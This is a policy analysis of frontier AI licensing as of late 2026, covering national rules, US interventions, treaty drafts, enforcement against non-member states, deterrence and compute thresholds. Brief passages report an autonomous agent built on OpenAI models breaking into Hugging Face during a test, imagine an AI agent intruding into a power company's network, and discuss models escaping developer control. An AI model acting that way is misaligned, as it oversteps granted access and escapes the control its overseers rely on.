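As of early December 2026, no state appears to require developers to get safety approval before training a frontier model. Several have powers over a model's release, and some have powers after release.

| Rule | Before training | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice when a run passes, or will pass, 10^25 FLOP | No approval | The Commission can demand changes, restrict or withdraw a model, and fine its developer |
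| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | None | Security assessment and registration of many public services | Authorities can act against a service |
| US framework under the June 2026 order | None | Voluntary government testing | No power of its own; the government has used export controls |
| White House accord, September 2026 | None | Companies' own controls and auditors | None |
| Illinois SB 315, as lawmakers passed it | None | Public safety plans | Reports on outside testing and on incidents |
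| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | None | Published safety plans | Incident reports |

The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. A company planning Run B for the European market would have to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run would pass the threshold, while Run A would not require a notice. The Commission could not forbid Run B, though it could later keep the model off the market.

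China comes closer to licensing AI than any Western state, but its controls apply to products. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, says that Beijing can veto which AI products its citizens use and what content they may produce. The rules exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they protect political control over content but would let a company train a dangerous model and use it internally without approval.

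American states rely on disclosure. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* describes SB 315 as requiring the largest companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if deaths may be imminent. New York's legislature first voted to ban the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated the ban out of the act before it took effect. This is a small example of the pressure a licensing law would face.

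### The refusals of June 2026

The United States has stopped a leading domestic developer from offering models to the public. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order disclaiming any mandatory licensing, but ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and the public lost access to them. According to Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, the department lifted the controls on 30 June. OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the government's request, and the administration cleared a wide release on 8 July.

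These events count against the claim that a government will never restrain its own leading developers, but they are poor evidence for licensing. The restrictions lasted 18 days for Anthropic and 12 for OpenAI, and they concerned models the companies had already trained. The government had also been in conflict with Anthropic since February, when the Defense Department labeled it a supply-chain risk after a dispute over autonomous weapons and surveillance. The liberal Center for American Progress concedes that the June controls may have been legitimate, but points to the administration's record of punishing opponents. Outsiders cannot tell whether safety was the reason, because the government published no standard that the models had failed.

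A licensing office without independence can approve a dangerous model from the government's friends and block a safe one from its critics. The James Madison Institute warns that an executive who can block a company's revenue can extract concessions from the company. Companies that expect this have a reason to cultivate officials, which is another route to regulatory capture.

Competition also limited how long people expected the restrictions to last. *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (June 2026), by the risk-analysis firm RANE, argued that limiting American models could hand Chinese rivals a victory. It quotes OpenAI as saying the government's access process should not become the long-term default. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licensing in 2023. These positions can be consistent, since a company can support licensing under published rules while objecting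 to restrictions imposed by a phone call.

In July, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), ChinaTechNews' repost of CNBC's reporting, said that officials had begun choosing who got early access to new models, although a White House official said the administration did not approve releases. The administration's voluntary framework would let companies submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. Its text was still secret in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). A compulsory version would need legislation from Congress. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a permit system without it.

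### From October to December

The American testing office has become less independent. ControlAI had wanted to turn it into a commission modelled on the SEC. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that, according to two former officials, the White House had asked the office's staff to report to it informally. The office, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. It runs on $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets and about a fiftieth of what Abecassis and colleagues estimate the leading training run cost in 2025.

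Underfunding a regulator can have the same effect as capture, even if no one is corrupt. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposed framework that would require a center to test every frontier model before release. The center could not block a model, and developers could release theirs if it missed the testing deadline. An understaffed center would therefore let models through by running out of time.

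The September accord between Trump and six companies puts the companies in charge of their own checks. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines the White House set on 3 December. Each company is to hire its own external auditor by the end of the year, and an independent committee of its board is to review compliance by 31 January 2027. The accord remains voluntary, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

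Congress may change this. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Those majorities fall short of the two thirds needed to override a veto, and the law firm Crowell & Moring considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

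*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the regulator limit the growth of a model's capabilities or the inputs to its development. If "inputs" includes computation, this would be the first American power to restrict a training run before it starts. But most of the draft's measures would start 18 months after enactment, so mid-2028 at the earliest.

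None of the three seems designed to guard against regulatory capture. The president can fire the Commerce Secretary at will, and the Secretary is also responsible for promoting American industry. A 2023 framework from Sen. Blumenthal's office would have put licensing under an independent oversight body instead.

A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the Homeland Security Department order a slowdown or shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. They introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill might not have covered that breach, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), because the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model. A law that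 covers only products on sale would miss the period before release, which is the main focus of the treaty drafts.

Companies are also writing bills. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft under which only the Commerce Department could halt a model, and only by persuading a federal judge in Washington. The department would have to show a foreseeable, near-term danger that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer would cause more than $1 billion in losses or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. After June, Anthropic has an obvious reason to want a judge involved. But this safeguard protects companies better than the public, because a judge can block an unjustified halt but cannot order one that a department captured by the industry never requests.

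### Harm across borders and the laxest state

The argument for moving some decisions to an international body holds even if national regulators are competent and honest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a training run would bring its home country $20 billion but carries a one-in-a-thousand chance of a disaster costing the world $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output. The expected damage is $100 billion. If the home country would suffer 4 percent of the damage, a regulator who counts only its own citizens would weigh $4 billion of expected harm against $20 billion of gain, and approve. If the country would suffer a quarter of the damage, its expected harm would be $25 billion, and the regulator would refuse. The United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output, so its regulator might have reason enough to refuse, but most other countries' regulators would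 not.

That difference creates regulatory arbitrage, in which companies take their business to the state with the weakest rules. A developer could do this without moving its staff, by renting chips abroad and sending the code. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, has done so, though apparently because China had too few chips, not because its rules were too strict.

If a company can go wherever it gets permission, a dangerous run is stopped only when every state able to host it refuses. If each state's regulator has a 90 percent chance of refusing, two states would stop the run 81 percent of the time and four would stop it about 66 percent of the time. An international body that was right 70 percent of the time would do better than four such regulators but worse than two. The United States and China hold about 90 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, so the case for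 internationalizing the decision depends a good deal on whether other countries acquire enough chips to host a frontier run. The calculation assumes that regulators err independently. If they all relax their standards at once during a race, the number of states matters less.

States could reduce arbitrage without an international licenser by requiring permission both from the state where the chips are and from the state where the developer has its headquarters. A company would then have to move both its chips and its headquarters to avoid a strict regulator. One American rule already depends on where a company has its headquarters. Since 19 November 2026, certain chip shipments to overseas data centers have needed a license if the data center supplies significant computing power to companies based in China (Kasanmascheff, 2026, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*).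 An operator can also need a license before it starts serving such a customer with chips it already has.

Fraza's *США обмежують доступ китайських компаній до обчислювальних потужностей для ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters reporting, says that American restrictions on Chinese companies' access to computing power could push Z.AI's next flagship model from late 2026 into 2027. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, expects the gap between its large models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to foreign computing. So in late 2026 Chinese developers may need American permission for the chips they train on, while American developers need no one's permission. This doesn't prove that Washington would never license its own companies, but it shows that a government finds it easier to slow foreign developers' training runs than those of its own developers.

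The cross-border argument applies to only some of the five licensing powers. If states share an upper limit, companies cannot seek a laxer one among them. Foreign inspectors, or at least foreigners who read the regulator's reasons, could catch an approval that served only the home country. Decisions about privacy, consumer products or small models can stay national, because a bad decision mostly hurts the people who elected the government responsible. Trager and colleagues' minimum standards follow roughly this division.

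### Capturing the international body instead

An international body would answer to the same governments, and industries have captured such bodies before. The International Whaling Commission was founded in 1946 to conserve whales, but for much of its first two decades it set quotas that suited the whaling countries, and some species nearly disappeared. If the leading AI states supplied most of an agency's money and experts, it could be just as lenient with them. Its mistakes would also affect more countries, because national regulators could not apply stricter rules unless the treaty allowed it.

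An international body could also deadlock. In 2017, investigators working for the United Nations and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) found that Syria had used sarin. Russia, Syria's ally, then vetoed the renewal of their mandate. But the following June, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify the perpetrators of such attacks, a vote Russia could not veto. Voting rules can therefore limit deadlock, at least for investigations. The United States or China would be less likely to accept a majority vote on its own companies' training runs.

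A deadlock in the international body stops a training run if the run needs the body's consent, as in MIRI's November draft, but lets it continue if a national approval stands until the body orders a halt. Drafters who distrust national regulators should therefore require consent, even though this gives a rival an easy way to block harmless runs.

### What would count as evidence

The best evidence that national regulators would refuse their own developers would be a case where one refused a leading domestic developer's training run on safety grounds, published its reasons, and kept to its decision after the company appealed and lobbied. The case would be more convincing if a foreign competitor were going ahead with a similar run. The American interventions of June 2026 involved a leading domestic developer but met none of the other conditions.

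An absence of refusals would be hard to interpret. Applicants often withdraw or change a plan when they learn that a regulator is unhappy, so a good regulator might rarely issue a formal refusal. Observers would need to see how many applications companies withdrew or amended, and what the regulator's technical staff had recommended. Documents showing that staff had advised refusal and a minister had ordered approval would be strong evidence of regulatory capture.

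The fear that companies will move to the state with the weakest rules can be tested once the first state adopts a real training license. The fear is exaggerated if companies keep training at home, but if they sign leases abroad within months, a national license without a common limit will mainly affect where the next model is trained.

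## How the drafts deal with rival states and states that stay out

The company behind Runs A and B is based in a state that has joined a treaty, but that state's main rival has not. Suppose a company in the rival state also has 10,000 H100 chips and starts Run B on them. The run will finish in about four months, and neither the first state's regulator nor the international body can stop it. The regulator can refuse licenses only to its own companies, and the international body only to companies in member states. Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it.

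Each draft needs a way to influence governments that have not consented, and the options depend partly on who grants the licenses. If states keep that power, the treaty still works when a rival stays out, but its members have only the tools any government already has, such as talks, trade restrictions and export controls on chips. If an international body can veto training runs, either the rival accepts the veto or other states have to impose it. MIRI's drafts openly accept that imposing it could mean using military force.

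### Reports and talks in the 2023 treaty

Article II of Miotti's treaty requires each member to monitor AI development, investigate credible threats, and report to the UN Security Council any "individual or group" it suspects of building highly dangerous AI. That wording fits a company or a criminal gang better than a rival government. If it does cover governments, the Council could act against a small state, as it did when it sanctioned North Korea. But the United States and China, the states most likely to build such a system, could each veto any binding measure.

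Article IX of Miotti's treaty commits members to negotiate in good faith to end an AI arms race. It adapts Article VI of the NPT, which has committed the nuclear powers to do the same for nuclear weapons since 1970. The number of states with nuclear weapons has since grown from five to nine. Rivals that stay out of Miotti's treaty do not have to join the talks.

Miotti's treaty contains no rule on trade with non-parties. Members may not transfer an AI system above the moratorium threshold, so a member could not give a model like that to a rival outside the treaty, but it could sell the rival the chips to train one. Under the NPT, members may supply nuclear material and specialized equipment to states without nuclear weapons only under IAEA safeguards. Miotti's treaty adapts several other NPT clauses, and a similar rule for chips would have been easy to add.

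Article XIII lets any member leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized its "supreme interests". It must give its reasons in a notice to the UN Secretary-General, and the withdrawal takes effect six months later. The most obvious extraordinary event would be a rival racing ahead outside the treaty. That could easily happen, because the treaty enters into force after only two ratifications. If Britain and Canada ratified first, both would have to forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP while American and Chinese companies carried on.

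The six months give the other members some warning, but the departing state keeps its chips, could build the data center during the notice period, and could start Run B as soon as the notice expires. The NPT requires only three months' notice, and North Korea showed how little protection that can give. In 1993 it gave notice, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it announced that it needed only the remaining day of notice, and it tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006.

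### Trade, cloud access and a share in the laboratory

Jurisdictional certification treats a rival that stays out as an uncertified state. Trager and colleagues propose that certified states ban imports from uncertified states of goods whose supply chains "embody AI". Certified states could also stop exporting specialized chips to them. Belfield's plan uses only the chip restriction, through its agreement among chip suppliers.

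The import ban would be hard to apply. The Montreal Protocol, which Trager and colleagues cite, banned trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-parties and asked its members to consider banning products made with those chemicals but not containing them. In 1993 the members decided that this second ban was not feasible. Most goods made using AI would pose the same problem, because a shirt designed with an uncertified model looks like any other shirt. The protocol's simpler trade rules may still have helped, since every UN member has now joined it. That suggests export controls on chips would be more useful than the import ban, because customs officers can at least count chips.

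A trade ban also works much better against a small economy than against China. In April 2025 the United States raised tariffs on most Chinese goods to 145 percent, then cut them to 30 percent in a truce about a month later. If certified states could not keep up a ban for longer than that, China could wait it out.

MAGIC's moratorium would bind only the states that sign it. Cloud providers in those states could refuse to rent chips to a rival state's companies, but this wouldn't stop companies that own chips at home. A rival with its own data centers could soon have much stronger models than MAGIC, which would advance only as fast as its researchers could prove its models safe.

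MAGIC has one advantage over the drafts that rely on penalties, which is that it offers a rival state a share in the technology it would otherwise race to build. A government that fears falling behind might value that share more than it fears sanctions. However, Hausenloy and colleagues would limit the most advanced research to a few members, and a rival would want to know whether it was one of them before it stopped its own companies from building the technology.

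The Conditional AI Safety Treaty needs both rivals, the United States and China, as members from the start. Joining is fairly easy because members can keep training until the institutes find an unacceptable risk. A member that received such a finding would hold one of the most powerful models in the world, and would then be most tempted to ignore the finding or leave the treaty.

General treaty law would not help much after a serious breach. Article 60 of the Vienna Convention lets the other parties suspend the treaty, which here would mean resuming their own training. If the danger is a model that nobody can control, training a second one would increase it.

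Under *A Narrow Path*, national licensing goes ahead whatever rival states do, and the plan's summary lists no penalty for staying out, even in the international phase. ControlAI's later proposal for an American-led deal relies on persuasion. If China refused, the American regulator would still have to decide whether to license Run B while a Chinese company trained the same model.

### Chip denial and force in MIRI's drafts

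Article I of both MIRI drafts allows only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence without supervision. Article VI of the September draft, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, would normally bar any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to a non-party. It also requires ISIA to authorize and track sales of other advanced chips, defined as those made with 28-nanometer or finer technology. These include the processors in ordinary phones and laptops, so a country that stayed out would need ISIA's permission to import basic electronics.

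The notes mention further steps, such as barring outsiders from renting chips in member states or using AI models online. The notes also present the right to make and own chips without intervention by other states as a reason to join.

Chip denial works slowly against a state that already has chips. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and even the lower number is ten times the cluster assumed for Run B. AI chips are typically useful for only a few years, so denial would eventually hurt a country that couldn't make its own. China is trying to make its own. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the best AI chip it could buy under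 license. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, and thought China was probably many years behind. If he is right, denial could hold China back for some years, and most other countries for much longer.

Non-parties would not be subject to inspection, because the Council can only ask them for information. Article X encourages but does not require members to help one another spy on non-parties.

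Article XI requires a member suspected of cheating to acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for an explanation. In five days a 10,000-chip cluster could perform about 2.2×10^24 operations, more than twice the ban's limit, and MIRI accepts in its notes that the deadline may need to be shorter. If the Council finds a violation, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions".

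Article XII, nearly the same in both drafts, allows Protective Actions when credible evidence shows that anyone, including a non-party, is trying to build superintelligence or is about to. A single member may then act without a vote, and the Council reviews the action only afterward. Outside emergencies, the member must first try other measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. If those fail, it may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. It must publish its reasons and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use the action to take territory or change a government.

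The drafts presume that an unauthorized run above their limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, so Run B could expose the rival to an attack. Article XII requires that any action be necessary and proportionate, which should rule out bombing a data center over an ordinary commercial model. But the state considering the attack is the first to judge whether it meets those requirements.

The drafts justify such attacks as self-defense under Article 51 of the UN Charter, which refers to cases where "an armed attack occurs". States disagree about how far this covers an attack that has not happened. When Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and claimed self-defense, the Security Council unanimously condemned the strike. Members of MIRI's treaty would promise not to treat a Protective Action as aggression, but that promise would not bind a non-member that was attacked. The treaty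 could also conflict with existing alliances. If Britain joined and the United States did not, Britain would have to avoid impeding reasonable measures against American projects, even though the NATO treaty commits it to help defend the United States.

MIRI's precedents include the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. Each target was much weaker than its attackers and had no nuclear weapons. The results are uncertain even against weaker states. In November 2026, 17 months after the strikes on Iran, Trump was still telling Xi Jinping that Iran "cannot have a nuclear weapon", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Article XII's threat is plausible if the United States and China act together against a third country. If either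 threatened to bomb the other's data centers, it would risk nuclear war.

### Leaving MIRI's treaty

Article XV of Scher and colleagues' draft uses the same "supreme interests" formula as Miotti's treaty but makes leaving much harder. A withdrawing state must give twelve months' notice and, during that year, either move all its covered clusters and chipmaking equipment abroad into Council-approved custody or make them permanently inoperable. After it leaves, other states may still use Protective Actions against it. The September draft has the same rule, with ISIA supervising the removal.

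A government that wanted to leave in order to build superintelligence would be unlikely to hand over its chips first. The clause is more useful as a warning, because if the government refused to begin removing the chips, other states would know months before the withdrawal took effect. MIRI suggests stronger measures that negotiators could add. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centers to shut them down permanently, require chips that need several countries' approval to keep running, or place important data centers in third countries that could seize them.

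Scher and colleagues admit that the agreement could fail. If leaders suspected a secret project that nobody could find, they might have to choose between tolerating that risk and leaving the agreement to build superintelligence themselves. Keeping chips in declared data centers makes it possible to leave quickly.

| Draft | A rival that never joins | A member that breaks the rules |
|---|---|---|
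| Miotti's treaty | Possible report to the Security Council; members may still sell it chips | Consultation and negotiation |
| *A Narrow Path* | National licensing goes ahead without it; no stated penalty | Phase 1 institutions, with no stated penalty |
| Jurisdictional certification | Loses trade with certified states, perhaps chips too | Loses its certificate, with the same effect |
| Conditional AI Safety Treaty | Ineffective if the rival is the United States or China | Must stop training after the institutes' finding, but enforces this itself |
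| MAGIC | Members' cloud providers block its large runs | No procedure described |
| MIRI, September draft | Loses access to chips; sanctions, then possibly force | Council majority can act; any member may use force as a last resort |
| MIRI, November draft | Much the same | Council needs American and Chinese consensus; any member may use force as a last resort |

### Deterrence without a licensing body

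Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that great powers can restrain one another without a common licensing authority. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang, who ran Scale AI at the time, is now Meta's chief AI officer.

Hendrycks and colleagues start from the position of a state that watches a rival approach superintelligence. A rival that succeeds may dominate everyone else, and one that loses control of the system puts everyone in danger. The watching state therefore has a strong reason to sabotage the project, and a rival that expects sabotage has less reason to start. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the great powers.

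Sabotage could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, then escalate to open attacks on power supplies and finally to missile strikes on data centers. To limit escalation, the paper recommends that governments explain these steps to one another in advance, build data centers far from cities, and share enough information to distinguish ordinary AI work from a bid for dominance. It also recommends tracking AI chips and protecting model weights to keep both away from terrorists.

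Of the five licensing powers, this arrangement gives every strong state an informal power to stop a run anywhere, but nobody outside the home country approves runs. Run B would probably go ahead in both countries, because neither government would risk a war over a commercial model. States don't have to sign anything, which is a big advantage over the treaty drafts when the two main powers distrust each other.

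Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government values controlling the first superintelligence at 100 and would lose 20 if its rivals wrecked the project. If the rivals succeed with probability p, trying is worth 100(1 − p) − 20p to the government, which is positive unless p is above about 83 percent. To deter it, the rivals would have to detect and stop about five attempts out of six. If heavier penalties raised the loss to 100, stopping half the attempts would be enough. The government's own beliefs can matter more than the chance of being stopped or the size of the penalty. If it thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its superintelligence would cause a disaster in which it would lose 1,000, then even an undisturbed project is worth 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 1,000, or −10, and it has no reason to try even if nobody threatens it.

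So persuading governments of the danger could do more than better sabotage would. Wang seems to have moved toward seeing the danger. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes an essay he published on 22 November 2026, in which he finds it "hard to imagine" that humans would keep control of a superintelligence far more capable than they are.

Deterrence has two main weaknesses. Nobody has agreed what counts as a bid for dominance, so a government could attack a harmless project or respond too late to a real bid. Secret sabotage also looks a lot like an accident. If an AI agent broke into a Chinese power company's network, Beijing would have to guess whether an American laboratory had lost control of it or Washington had sent it.

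### MIRI's treaty as a defensive coalition

MIRI's drafts use much of the logic of deterrence. Their notes call the "deterrence regime" in Article XII core to the treaty's effectiveness, and say the article states the threat openly to make the incentives clear and misuse less likely. The treaty can therefore work as a defensive coalition whose members agree in advance on what they will prevent and promise not to retaliate when one of them acts.

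This would fix some of the weaknesses of informal deterrence. A limit of 10^24 FLOP is a much clearer line than a bid for dominance. Inspectors would check the declared data centers, so intelligence services could concentrate on finding hidden ones. An attack would also have a defined end, because the attacker must end it when the coalition certifies that the dangerous work has stopped.

The coalition would not need every country to join. Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China together could persuade nearly all other states to join, using security guarantees, access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses and, where necessary, sanctions. They think the two could suppress development by any state that refused. The NPT has lasted despite a few failures (India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left), but MIRI says a single superintelligence "cannot be allowed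 to happen even once".

But this only deals with third countries. If China stayed out, a coalition led by the United States could restrict chip exports and threaten sabotage. That is roughly what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, with an inspectorate for members added. The United States would then have to refuse its own companies every training run above 10^24 FLOP while Chinese companies continued with the chips they had. Governments would be more likely to accept informal deterrence than that version of the treaty. If both powers joined, the coalition looks better than informal deterrence, because the main danger would come from countries they could pressure together.

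### Washington and Beijing in 2026

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about licensing or limits on training. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported on 21 September that their teams had discussed AI during trade consultations. Four days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the dialogue would meet by November. The name is misleading because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version, which calls it an "AI Dialogue" about "risks and benefits".

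The planned US-China incident channel could reduce the danger of mistaking an accident for sabotage. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who thinks one trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other online resources in either country. He points out that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. In the United States, only state laws require such reporting, so even this channel depends on national regulation that is still incomplete.

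Around 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. Such an exchange would be a modest first step toward the common testing that the Conditional AI Safety Treaty requires. As of early December, there seems to be no public record that a formal round of the dialogue took place in November.

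Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough.

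At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". That seems to rule out every draft in which an international body licenses, caps or pauses training. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call for AI development to be a "symphony of international cooperation". But Xi's proposals concern open-source models and help for developing countries, neither of which would require China to accept foreign inspectors.

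Competition between the United States and China may be the obstacle to an agreement. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the United States is ahead in AI but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up. A common limit on training would end the American lead and stop China just when it hoped to pull ahead. Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models. McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries allow.

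The United States is already using chip denial, the first measure against non-parties in MIRI's drafts. The Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. Under MIRI's drafts, a country could regain access to chips by joining and accepting limits on training, but neither government appears to have offered the other that trade.

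## Who sets the limits, and whether the numbers still work

If Washington and Beijing traded access to chips for limits on training, they would also have to settle who could change the limits later. That power can matter more than the power to grant licenses, because approving Run A lets one company train one model, while raising a ban from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP makes Run B, and every run like it, eligible for approval in all member states.

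The voting rules in MIRI's September draft, on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site, seem backwards. Article IV requires two thirds of the fifteen-member Council to exempt one project from the ban, while Article III requires only a majority of the members present and voting to change the ban itself. With everyone present, ten governments would have to agree before a hospital could train one medical model above the limit, but eight could raise the limit for everybody. The Director-General would have to propose the change first, which is some protection.

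A limit can also loosen without a vote, because training methods improve and the same amount of computation produces a more capable model each year. A ban that stays at 10^24 FLOP would permit stronger models in 2026 than in 2023. A government that wants looser rules therefore only needs to stop others from lowering the number.

### How fast a fixed limit loosens

Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. It comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and others of language models released between 2012 and 2023, with an uncertainty range from a little under 2× to a little over 5×.

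In December 2025 Aaron Scher, lead author of MIRI's November draft, published a much higher figure, 16× to 60× a year. He measured how much less computation a later developer needed to match an existing model, using models from 2023 to 2025 and including gains from post-training (further training after the main run). He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes. Catching up is also easier than leading, because a follower can copy methods and train on the leader's output.

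Suppose that a treaty had set a ban at 10^24 FLOP in late 2023 and nobody had changed it.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What 10^24 FLOP buys in late 2026, in late-2023 computation | Ban needed in late 2026 to keep the original effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 2.7×10^25 FLOP | 3.7×10^22 FLOP |
| 6× | 2.2×10^26 FLOP | 4.6×10^21 FLOP |
| 16× | 4.1×10^27 FLOP | 2.4×10^20 FLOP |

The table assumes that the gain is the same every year and for runs of every size, that all developers can use the best methods, and that the treaty does nothing to slow research. The last assumption fits Miotti's treaty, which defines "algorithmic improvement" in Article I but doesn't restrict it. The 16× row is probably too high, since followers can't keep gaining at that rate once they have caught up.

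If training efficiency improves 3× a year, a company in late 2026 could lawfully train a model slightly stronger than GPT-4, which took about 2×10^25 FLOP. Few people now consider GPT-4 dangerous. At 6× a year, the largest permitted run would match one that used about eleven times GPT-4's computation. Run A uses half the permitted computation, so even at 3× it would achieve what took 1.35×10^25 FLOP in late 2023, more than thirteen times the limit as states understood it when they signed.

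DeepSeek-V3 offers a rough check on the 3× figure. It came out 21 months after GPT-4, and Scher and colleagues estimate that its training used 3×10^24 FLOP, about a seventh as much as GPT-4's. If the two models were equally good, a gain of 3× a year would produce almost exactly that ratio. But DeepSeek-V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most standard tests, so the true gain was probably more than 3× a year.

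The same arithmetic weakens MIRI's own limit. Scher and colleagues set it at a third to a fifth of the computation used for the near-frontier models they had in mind in August 2025, partly as a buffer against better methods. If methods improve 3× a year, that buffer lasts twelve to eighteen months, so it is running out around now. At 6×, it ran out by the middle of 2026. MIRI nevertheless kept 10^24 in its summary of May 2026. A government signing today would therefore be accepting a weaker rule than MIRI designed. This doesn't show that a training run within the limit would be dangerous, because people have used models of that strength for two years without a catastrophe.

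### The numbers against real training runs

By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 FLOP. Its largest public estimate for a training run was about 5×10^26 FLOP, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025.

| Limit | FLOP | Grok 4 compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ban in the 2023 treaty and both MIRI drafts | 10^24 | 500 times |
| ControlAI's training license | 10^25 | 50 times |
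| TAISC's ceiling for its joint laboratory | 2.5×10^25 | 20 times |
| Belfield's line for national regulation | 10^26 | 5 times |
| Aguirre's cap | 10^27 | Half |

Epoch found in 2024 that the computing power used in the largest training runs was growing fourfold a year. If that growth has continued, a run would have passed Aguirre's cap in early 2026. Developers rarely publish their computing totals, so outsiders can't confirm this.

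A license threshold is supposed to select the few models that deserve a close look. As computation becomes cheaper, more developers cross it, and the regulator has to raise it or hire more staff. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Regulators have to lower the threshold for a ban over time, because a ban is supposed to keep everyone below a certain level of ability, and better methods reach that level with less computation every year.

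A single number therefore can't serve both purposes for long. An outdated number does limited harm in the kind of filter Pistillo and colleagues recommend, because officials would read some unnecessary files or miss a model they could still examine before release. Kumar and Manning also looked at a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. They expected it to catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year. That would suit ControlAI's license well, but the threshold would be useless as a ban because each new record run would raise it.

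*Beyond the Threshold*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, argues that fixed thresholds will always become outdated as AI changes, and uses DeepSeek-R1 and the European Union's 10^25 threshold as examples. The EU can change its threshold without passing a new law. Scholefield and colleagues point out that Biden's executive order and California's SB 1047, a safety bill the governor vetoed in 2024, also let officials revise their thresholds. Of the three, only the European rule is in force, and officials have not used their power to change its threshold since the Act passed in 2024.

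### What a training total leaves out

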